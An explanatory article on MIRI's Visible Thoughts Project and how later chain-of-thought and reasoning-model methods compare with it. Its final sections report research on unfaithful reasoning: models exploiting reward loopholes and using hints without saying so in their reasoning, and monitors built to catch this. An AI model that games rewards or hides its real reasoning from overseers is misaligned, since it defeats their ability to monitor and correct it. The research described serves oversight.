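# MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project in hindsight: chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

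## What did MIRI propose in 2021, and what became of it?

The Visible Thoughts Project aimed to teach a language model to write out its thoughts as it produced its output. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the project in November 2021 and offered $1.2 million for the hand-written dataset it needed. MIRI closed the project in May 2024 without reporting the training experiment that the data was for. Meanwhile, other researchers achieved something similar by cheaper methods. They found that language models solve many problems better when they write intermediate reasoning first, and AI companies now train their leading models to do so at length. MIRI, by contrast, wanted written thoughts so that people could see what a model was doing.

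A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the text that actually comes next gets a high probability. The model can then write by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, so that the model's output resembles that data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without example text to copy, a person or a program scores its attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning can change the answer because each new piece of text depends on the text before it. MIRI's plan relied on fine-tuning with thoughts written by people and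 involved no reinforcement learning.

### The hypothesis and the dungeon runs

In its announcement, MIRI hypothesized that training language models on "visible thoughts" could make them more understandable "(and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal)". The people who build or operate the system would see the thoughts, but its users would see only the output.

MIRI chose text adventures as its test case. In AI Dungeon, a popular game at the time, a human player types actions and a language model acts as the dungeon master, the player who describes the world and decides what happens in a role-playing game. MIRI wanted transcripts of such games in which the author also recorded the dungeon master's thinking at every step, and it called them thought-annotated dungeon runs. It chose stories because English paragraphs were among the things that AI systems of 2021 produced best,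 and because a reasonably introspective author can explain why a story should go one way and not another.

The announcement came with the opening of a run about a student at a magical academy that zombies are attacking. The thoughts always refer to the hero as "Prota". In the first scene Prota, who missed the tour of the academy, follows a roommate, Lior, to breakfast and hears a shout in the distance. The next step then runs as follows:

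- Thoughts: the shout comes from Morven, an aggressive first-year Fire mage who has just found a zombie and is going to attack it with fire, out of sight. Lior recognises the voice and knows about the fire magic, but knows nothing of the zombie, and so will worry that Morven is about to set something alight.
- Prompt, which is the text the player sees: Lior says that it sounded like Morven and hopes the Academy will not burn down.
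- Player action: a question about whether to go and look, or whether that is too dangerous.
- Outcome: the same question, which the dungeon master restates as part of the story, as something "you" say to Lior. A short thought before it settles whom Prota is talking to.

The zombie appears in the thoughts but not in the prompt, so someone who reads only the story learns that a roommate is nervous about a fire but not what is coming.

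MIRI asked for several kinds of thought, each marked differently in the text. Plain text was for reasoning inside the fictional world, such as what Lior knows. Parentheses were for reasoning about the story as a story, such as where the tension lies or what the player is probably wondering. Square brackets held facts to remember for later, such as that Morven is a Fire mage. Optional curly braces were for thinking about one's own thinking, as when a dungeon master notices that the plot has no obvious way forward and backs up. In a later guide for writers, MIRI used Sherlock Holmes to explain the difference between in-world and story-level reasoning. If asked why Holmes met the thief in the alley, Dr Watson would say that the thief was on the way back from the pub, while Arthur Conan Doyle would say that the characters were stuck and needed a clue. MIRI called these "Watsonian" and "Doylist"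 thoughts, and wanted both.

### Why the thoughts had to come first

MIRI wrote that the thoughts should "play an active role in constructing the output", as distinct from explaining what had happened in the dungeon. A thought can influence the story text only if the model writes the thought first. If the thought comes afterward, it depends on the story and can be no more than a plausible justification for it.

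Two authors wrote MIRI's sample run, taking turns on actions, thoughts and prompts so that whoever wrote a thought never wrote the prompt that followed from it. If a thought left out something important, the gap showed at once because the other author could not work from it. Some readers of the announcement suggested a cheaper method, adding thoughts to existing stories. Someone who had tried this replied that it was harder than thinking real thoughts and writing down the prompt that resulted, and that most of the labour was in the thoughts anyway.

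### The training plan and the tests of success

Once the dataset existed, MIRI intended to retrain a large pretrained model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's T5. Its initial idea was to train the model in two modes. Write *h* for the recent history of the run (as much of its latest part as fits into the model), *t* for the next thought and *s* for the next prompt. The first mode takes *h* and predicts *t*. The second takes *h* together with *t* and predicts *s*. Training minimises the log loss in both cases:

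- thought mode: −log p(*t* | *h*)
- prompt mode: −log p(*s* | *h*, *t*)

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a word is about 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. In use, the model would alternate between the modes, writing a thought and then story text based on it. It would then receive the player's action and add all of this to the history.

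Both modes train the model purely to imitate, and neither formula includes a reward for a good story or a useful thought. The link between thought and story had to come from the data. If an author's thoughts really determined what the author wrote next, a model that used the thought would predict the prompt better than one that ignored it. This is probably why MIRI cared so much about the quality of the authors' introspection. Whether a model trained this way would write thoughts that reflect its own computation is a separate question, and some readers doubted it from the start.

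MIRI named three signs of success. An untrained observer who reads the thoughts should be able to predict accurately where the story is going in the short run. The thoughts should, at least occasionally, explain why something in the story happened. And an operator who dislikes a development should be able to change the story in a controllable way by editing a thought. In the academy example, if an operator edited the thoughts so that Lior knows about the zombie, Lior's next line should be a warning instead of a worry about fire. The editing test is the most demanding because thoughts could match the story well enough to satisfy an observer without influencing it, whereas an edit that changes the story in the expected direction is evidence of influence. MIRI set no numerical threshold for any of the three in its announcement.

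MIRI also acknowledged that the experiment might fail because the available models weren't good enough. It guessed that the thoughts would help only a model closer to GPT-3 than to its weaker predecessor, GPT-2. It also thought it plausible that even GPT-3 would be "wholly unable" to use the dataset, in which case GPT-4 or a later system might be able to.

### Why MIRI wanted it

Many proposals for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, assume that AI systems will have thoughts humans can read. Some, for example, expect overseers to spot early signs of deception by inspecting a system's reasoning. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI and wrote the announcement, said he had little hope in such plans. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still wanted evidence on how far modern systems could be made to pass their thinking through readable text. Soares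 did not rank MIRI's project above Chris Olah's Circuits programme, which tries to find out directly what happens inside a network. He called MIRI's project less ambitious because it left the model's internal workings a black box and required only readable text on the way to the output.

The bounty was also partly a recruitment test. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that MIRI's main constraint was its capacity to carry out projects like this at all, and they hoped the bounty would bring in someone who could recruit and coordinate a pool of writers without constant supervision. Soares added that anyone good at this could expect a job offer. The terms reflect this motive, since the large sum would go to whoever showed that their process could scale, possibly before they had finished the work.

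MIRI had tried the project in private in mid-2021, before it made the public call. Soares thought training on such runs might make models more capable, for instance at keeping a long story consistent, and MIRI's policy was to try projects with that potential in private first. The private work went too slowly. By then others were publishing related results and the likely gain in capability looked modest, so MIRI opened the project to the public.

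### The size of the job, and the objections to it

MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) summarized the offer as $200,000 for the dataset and another $1 million for making it ten times larger.

| | One run | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Words, at about 300 a step | 300,000 | 30 million |
| Labour, by MIRI's estimate | 2 author-months | 20 author-years |
| Payment | $20,000 (first ten runs only) | $1 million |

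About 250 of the 300 words in a step were thoughts. At two author-months a run, a hundred runs would take nearly 17 author-years, so the figure of 20 allows some extra time. The payment per run fell by half between the stages, from $20,000 to $10,000, or from about 6.7 cents a word to 3.3. The organiser's own reward had to come out of the lower payment. The full offer was still a large sum for MIRI, equal to between 16% and 22% of a year's spending. MIRI (2024) put its yearly expenses for 2019–2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million.

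A commenter from EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, soon objected that a run would fill some 600 pages, while the models of the day could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which is roughly 1,500 words, or five steps. The commenter argued that many short, varied runs would train a better model than a few long ones. Short runs would also be easier to commission, because more people can write 60 pages than 600 and less is lost when one of them gives up. MIRI's side replied that long stories are easier to write per page because a premise needs room to develop, but MIRI said it would gladly pay in proportion for shorter runs that were complete and coherent. The same commenter offered EleutherAI's free help with the training, which suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle.

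One reader also complained about the pay, which he or she put at about 3.3 cents a word, compared with the 6 to 10 cents that most publications pay. The reader doubted that skilled writers would do such odd work for less than they could earn from ordinary short fiction. The complaint was fair for the hundred-run stage, but not for the first ten runs. Others wondered why MIRI did not use one of the companies that supply human-written data to AI developers.

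### What came of it

On 20 January 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported in a comment under the *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* that a run had met the quality bar for the first time. A team led by a user called Vanilla_cabs had written 266 steps of it and was still adding more. The team earned $5,320 at the partial-run rate of $20 a step. The 266 steps were about a quarter of one percent of the 100,000 in the full plan.

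In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set a flat rate of $10 a step for new runs, which equals the $1 million budget spread over 100,000 steps. Runs approved for full production before that January kept the old terms. By then MIRI had also changed how runs were produced. Its guide for writers describes a web application, paid trial batches, reviewers and individual contracts, and sets the length of a run at "a few hundred to a thousand" steps. A recruitment notice on a site for freelancers, WritersWeekly's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists steps of 250 to 450 words, so the pay was between 2.2 and 4 cents a word. MIRI had wanted one capable organiser to manage the writers, but it seems to have ended up managing them itself. It stopped taking on new writers on 12 October 2023.

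MIRI closed the project in May 2024. (The guide for writers gives the date as 31 May 2023, which must be a mistake, since writers could still apply that autumn.) MIRI (2024) explained in a newsletter that it had hoped for a new kind of dataset, an idea it had considered "relatively promising" though still a longshot, and that the bounty would attract someone able to build an organisation around the work. Neither happened, and machine learning had moved on, so data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked the many writers and support staff who had contributed over two and a half years.

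None of these reasons is evidence for or against the hypothesis. MIRI did not say that a model had failed to learn from the runs, or that one had learned to write thoughts but the thoughts were useless. It also did not say how many steps it bought. A few pieces of the data are public: the sample that came with the announcement, the partial run by Vanilla_cabs's team, and a thread in the same format that a participant wrote on a collaborative fiction site. There seems to be no public dataset of finished runs, no model trained on them and no result from any of the three tests, so the evidence on MIRI's hypothesis has to come from work that other people did for other purposes.

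## How does MIRI's plan compare with the methods that came after it?

Between October 2021 and January 2025, researchers found several other ways to get a language model to write out its thoughts before its output. All of them needed far less human writing than MIRI had planned to buy. They differ mainly in whether the thoughts come from paid writers, a computer program or the model itself. Most of this work used problems with a known correct answer, and it usually aimed to improve the model's answers.

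### Solutions written by people

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the dataset most similar to MIRI's, a month before MIRI announced its project. GSM8K contains about 8,500 school math problems with solutions in ordinary English. The OpenAI team hired freelancers for the first thousand, then used Surge AI, the kind of data company that some readers had suggested to MIRI. Other workers then solved each problem again, and the team fixed or discarded problems where the answers disagreed. MIRI could not have run the same check, because a story has no single correct next step. Even at a generous 100 words each, the solutions in GSM8K total less than a million words, compared with 30 million in MIRI's full plan.

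The team fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to imitate the solutions, much as MIRI intended to do with its runs. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when the team trained it to give only the answer. Training on human-written steps could therefore make a model more capable, at least in mathematics.

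More imitation looked like an inefficient way to improve, though. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times as much training data, or some 750,000 solutions, to solve 80% of the problems. They had more success with a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier learned from the first model's solutions, which the team labelled right or wrong by the final answer alone. Later methods made much more use of final answers as a training signal.

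The team also had an interest close to MIRI's. It asked for English instead of bare equations partly because it expected the data to "shed light on the properties of large language models' internal monologues". But its writers explained their work to a reader, whereas MIRI wanted authors to record their thoughts as they decided what to write.

### Steps written by a program

Within days of MIRI's announcement, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues at MIT and Google published *Show Your Work* (2021), which presented a method that needed no human-written thoughts. A language model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text, however hard the problem is. The team therefore gave the model a "scratchpad" for intermediate results, so that it could spread a long calculation over many pieces of text and look back at what it had already worked out before giving an answer.

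For addition, a program wrote the training examples using the method children learn at school. To add 29 and 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. The model learned by imitating 100,000 such examples. In a test on polynomials such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters got 50.7% right with a scratchpad and 31.8% without one.

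A harder task, predicting what a Python program will output, showed how much data this kind of imitation can need. With training examples from only 374 programming problems, a model using the scratchpad solved 5.1% of the test tasks, compared with 10.3% for a model that answered directly. The team then had a model write 17,000 more programs and ran them to record every step. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3%, and to 26.6% with further data from other sources. This supports MIRI's view that it needed a large dataset, but it also shows the advantage of a domain in which a computer can record the thoughts by running code.

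Nye and colleagues also checked whether the scratchpad helped only because the model saw more information in training. They trained models on addition with a scratchpad, then retrained them to answer directly. The scratchpad training did not significantly improve the direct answers, so the gain seems to come from writing out the steps when answering.

The terms "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" overlap. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, which stores results for later steps to reuse, from a chain of thought, which continues from one step to the next. By that definition, the facts that MIRI's authors put in square brackets were scratchpad entries, and most of their other thoughts were closer to a chain of thought.

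### A few examples in the prompt

In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, showed that a large model could write useful reasoning without extra training. The team put eight worked examples into the prompt, followed by a new question, and the model continued the pattern by writing its reasoning and then its answer. The reasoning in all eight examples totals a couple of hundred words, about as much as the thoughts in a single step of a MIRI run.

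One of these examples, in paraphrase, looks like this beside the step from MIRI's academy story:

| | Chain-of-thought example | MIRI step |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many are left? | Prota and Lior are on their way to breakfast when they hear a shout. |
| Thought | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. Taking away 35 leaves 39. | Morven has found a zombie and will attack it with fire. Lior knows the voice but not about the zombie, and so will worry about a fire. |
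| Output | 39 | Lior hopes that Morven will not burn down the Academy. |

The arithmetic leads to one answer, which a program can check. MIRI's thought would fit many different lines from Lior.

The effect on mathematics was large. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the GSM8K test problems when its examples contained only questions and answers, and 56.9% when they also contained reasoning. That was slightly better than the 55% that OpenAI had reached with fine-tuning and a verifier. (The PaLM results came in a later version of the paper. The first version had only LaMDA, an older Google model, which went from 6.5% to 14.3% by the final version's figures.)

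Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that such models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. A GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, also got worse, while the 175-billion version of GPT-3 improved from 15.6% to 46.9%. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, although PaLM's 62-billion version already rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. These results fit MIRI's guess about the size of model it would need.

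Two further experiments are relevant to MIRI's design. In one, the team put the reasoning after the answer in the examples. LaMDA then scored 6.1%, no better than with no reasoning, which supports MIRI's insistence that thoughts come first. In the other, the team replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. This did not help either (6.4%), so the extra length alone cannot explain the gain.

In the other experiment, different people wrote the reasoning. LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with reasoning written by three of the authors, and 11.1% with a deliberately terse version, all above the 6.5% it scored without written reasoning. The quality of the writing, which MIRI worked hard to control, thus mattered much less than including some sensible reasoning. Wording might matter more in a story than in a school mathematics problem, and even in this study it made a big difference on some tasks.

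*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) soon showed that even the examples were optional. It added only the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

### Training a model on its own reasoning

Prompting left the model itself unchanged. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to train a model to reason without a large hand-written dataset, which they considered too expensive to make for every interesting problem. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, works in a loop:

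1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. Where the model failed, tell it the correct answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. Keep this too, but remove the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model.

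The mathematics is very close to MIRI's. Write *x* for the question, *r* for the reasoning and *y* for the answer. The probability that the model gives answer *y* is a sum over all the reasoning it might write first:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*r* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The two factors correspond to MIRI's two modes if the story's history is the question *x*, the thought is the reasoning *r* and the next prompt is the answer *y*. Fine-tuning on reasoning that passed the filter minimises −log p(*r* | *x*) − log p(*y* | *x*, *r*), the sum of MIRI's two losses. MIRI would have paid an author to write *r*, while STaR takes it from the model and uses the answer to decide whether to keep it. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

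The STaR paper tested its method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. In arithmetic, GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time from examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right.

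The filter checks only the answer, and a random guess on a five-choice question is right one time in five, so some poor reasoning gets through. In the third step, the model writes its reasoning already knowing the answer, then trains on it as though it had not known. MIRI had two authors take turns to keep after-the-fact justification out of its data. Such justification may not matter much to someone who only wants better answers, and researchers kept comparing new methods with STaR. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as its main baseline but notes that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

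### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI published few details of o1's training and showed users only a summary of its chain of thought.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave a much fuller account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. The paper describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and briefly instructed it to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. A program rewarded the model for correct answers, which it checked by, for example, comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The model received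 a second reward for putting its reasoning between the markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, and this stage included no examples of human reasoning.

The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training compared them with one another. If *r* is the reward for an attempt, its "advantage" is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

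If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes all the text in the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and the text in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model has no difference to learn from. DeepSeek also limited how far the model could move in one update and penalised it for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

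R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

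DeepSeek deliberately left out human reasoning. It suspected that imitation would hold the model back, partly because people's written solutions often omit the moments when they check or reconsider. MIRI had asked its writers for something like those moments, in optional thoughts where a dungeon master notices a problem and backs up. R1-Zero's pretraining data also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, much of it with worked reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning developed an ability that people's writing had already helped to create.

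However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes the switching to pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages. The reward didn't discourage it, since a correct answer received the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

### Making the reasoning readable

DeepSeek built its second model, R1, partly to fix this. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable examples, numbering in the thousands. To make them, DeepSeek started with R1-Zero's reasoning and kept attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. People therefore mostly edited and checked the examples.

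The reason was mainly commercial. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like someone's first-person thoughts. It also warns that this style may create unwarranted trust, because its vividness mostly reflects DeepSeek's choices. MIRI's purpose was to help operators understand the model, and a style that pleases users does not necessarily do that.

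Making the reasoning readable hurt performance at first. After fine-tuning on the small set and a first round of work, this version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on the AIME. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test, this reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. Further training raised the finished R1's AIME score to 79.8%.

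One of the later stages used about 800,000 fine-tuning samples, including about 600,000 in which the model's own reasoning had reached a correct answer. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, making the whole set roughly a hundred times as long as the dataset MIRI had hoped to commission. Writing that much by hand would have been impractical.

The method works less well for the kind of task MIRI chose. DeepSeek says that a reliable reward is hard to construct for writing, and that a model can learn to exploit another model that judges its work. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used data made with human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. R1's general training data included creative writing and role-play, and for some general tasks another DeepSeek model wrote a chain of thought that people then checked. Still, a program can verify that 39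 chocolates is the correct answer far more easily than it can judge whether Lior's remark makes for a good story. Any remaining advantage of hand-written thoughts would probably be in fiction and other work that is hard to score.

### What recurred and what did not

The central mechanism of MIRI's plan, in which the model writes thoughts first and its output depends on them, is now standard. MIRI also planned to hide the thoughts from users. OpenAI did this with o1, whereas DeepSeek edited R1's reasoning with users in mind.

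Later methods did not train mainly on fiction, and they did not need hand-written thoughts on the scale MIRI proposed. They also dropped the separate mode for thoughts, so later models write their reasoning and answer as one continuous text with a marker between them. That change is smaller than it looks, because the loss on the reasoning and the loss on the answer add up to the loss on the continuous text.

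The later researchers' aims were almost the reverse of MIRI's. Wei and colleagues wanted models to solve harder problems and wrote that "interpretability is just a side effect".

| Method | Source of thoughts | Human-written thoughts | Training signal | Domain | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's plan | Paid authors | 100 runs, most of 30 million words | Imitation | Text adventures | Understandable models |
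| GSM8K fine-tuning | Paid problem writers | About 8,500 solutions | Imitation | School mathematics | Better answers |
| Scratchpad training | A program | None | Imitation | Arithmetic, running code | Accurate long calculations |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The model | Eight short examples for mathematics | None | Mathematics, common sense, symbol puzzles | Better answers |
| STaR | The model | About ten examples | Imitation of reasoning that reached correct answers | Arithmetic, common sense, school mathematics | Better answers |
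| R1-Zero | The model | None in this stage | Reward for correct answers and format | Mathematics, code, science, logic | Better answers |
| R1 | The model, with some rewriting | Edits to part of a set of thousands | Imitation and several rewards | As R1-Zero, plus general tasks | Better answers that users can follow |

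## Have written thoughts made models easier to understand, as MIRI hoped?

In the comments on MIRI's 2021 announcement, one reader objected that a model could predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would not show how it wrote the story. Another feared that people would mistake fluent thoughts for a description of the model's internal calculations. Someone answered the second reader by citing MIRI's editing test, in which an operator changes the thoughts and checks whether the story changes to match.

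Researchers have since run versions of this check on several models, though with exam questions instead of stories. Written thoughts usually affect the answer when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without them. They often have little effect on easy problems, and they can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers call them only partly faithful because they don't fully reflect the computation that produced the answer. But they have made models more monitorable, meaning that someone who reads them can better predict or detect what the model does. This is close to what MIRI wanted, although recent evidence suggests that the benefit is shrinking.

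### Editing the thoughts

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which people oversee a language model through the reasoning it writes out. This works only if that reasoning affects the result. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it did. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave an assistant model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and it wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question.

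In one question, the model had to work out what share of a fictional people owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly chose 7.2%. The team then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, left the question unchanged, and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked another wrong answer. The model had followed its edited reasoning rather than the correct number in the question.

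Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often a cut or an inserted mistake changed the answer, averaged over the places where the team made the change. A score of 0 means never and 1 means always.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cuts | Effect of mistakes |
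|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra problems and hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. Gains in accuracy therefore don't reliably show whether thoughts influence the output, which was the question that mattered to MIRI.

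Two other tests checked for reasoning hidden from the reader. Replacing the thoughts with rows of dots gave no benefit, as Wei and colleagues had also found. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded the thoughts, so the original wording probably did not carry information in a private code.

On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning also mattered less for larger models and easier sums. This is probably because larger models can solve more problems without writing anything. That is a problem for MIRI's plan, which needed a model large enough to write useful thoughts but not so capable that it could solve the problems without them. Lanham and colleagues also had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, so their tests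 could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not prove that the thoughts were faithful.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and some of that text comes after the model has effectively settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* measured how much. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tested DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with three ways of guessing the final answer partway through the reasoning:

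- a probe, which is a small program trained to read the answer from the model's internal numbers
- an interruption that forces the model to answer at once
- a second language model that reads the text written so far

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the first two methods could often identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning, before the second model could infer it from the text. The best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over the whole course of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved together, so the text there seems to have reflected the model's progress towards an answer as it happened.

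Goodfire also used the probe to stop R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%. On MMLU, which has easier questions, this cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the thoughts were unnecessary. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut 33% of the text with no loss of accuracy.

Moments when a model writes "wait" and reconsiders were twice as common in responses where the probe showed low confidence, but an individual "wait" did not reliably coincide with a change in what the probe detected. Many such moments in a response suggest that the model is uncertain, but they don't reliably show a reader where its reasoning changed.

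### What the thoughts leave out

A model's written thoughts can influence its answer and still leave out something else that influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) looked for such omissions by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model chooses A with the remark but another answer without it, the remark probably made the difference, and a full account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

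Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 usually did not mention the hint, and for some kinds of hint they almost never did, according to *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, a commentary on the study. When the answer was implicit in computer code, Claude never disclosed that it had used the code. The researchers wrote in a summary of the study that training the models to get more answers right improved disclosure only slightly before the gains levelled off. They also trained models on tasks with loopholes that gave a high score for the wrong behaviour. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, but in most cases their reasoning almost never mentioned doing so.

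A model trained on MIRI's runs could have had the same problem. A stray phrase in the player's action might change what Lior says while the thoughts mention only Morven and the zombie. An operator who read those thoughts would get a plausible explanation that left out the effect of the phrase.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the thoughts. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating them as explanations, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI, where a doctor might rely on the explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the hint test is too strict, because a short text can't include everything that contributed to an answer and can be incomplete without being false.

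METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offered a more practical reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggested treating the chain of thought as a tool that a model uses for memory and planning, and asking whether developers can learn enough from it to monitor the model. A clue such as a professor's opinion takes almost no reasoning to use, but METR also studied clues too complicated for a model to use without writing. For these, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*.

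METR's result seems more relevant to the dangers that worried MIRI. A model could use a hint without writing anything about it, but it would probably have to write something to plan a long deception. MIRI had also asked only that thoughts explain events in the story at least occasionally, which current models do easily.

### Why hard problems need written thoughts

The difference between easy and hard problems comes partly from the limit on computation that scratchpads were designed to get around. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses the results of the layer below it, both for the current token and for earlier ones. In an ordinary transformer, these results only move up the stack. Before it has to write a token, the model can therefore carry out a chain of dependent steps no longer than its number of layers.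 The new token then enters at the bottom of the stack, and the calculation can continue.

If each layer counts as one step, a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of about 100,000 steps, but it can take at most 100 in a row before passing through text that a person can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses "opaque serial depth" for the largest number of steps a model can take without passing through readable text.

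This partly answers the 2021 objection. A model can't solve a problem that needs 10,000 dependent steps by a mechanism unrelated to its written thoughts, because it can't carry out that many steps between one token and the next. But the text may still not mean what it appears to mean, and the argument doesn't apply to short chains of reasoning. Lior's nervous remark probably needs only a short chain, so a capable model may have little need of written thoughts when it writes fiction.

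### Using the thoughts for oversight

By 2025, researchers at competing companies agreed that readable reasoning was worth protecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that AI systems that "think" in human language offer a unique opportunity, because overseers can look for an intention to misbehave before the system acts on it. They accepted that some misbehaviour would escape notice. They also thought the opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how design and training decisions would affect it.

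OpenAI then built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, which it described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In some, the team changes something in the model's situation and checks whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In others, the monitor must identify which of several known methods the model used to solve a problem, or predict whether the model cheated.

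The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

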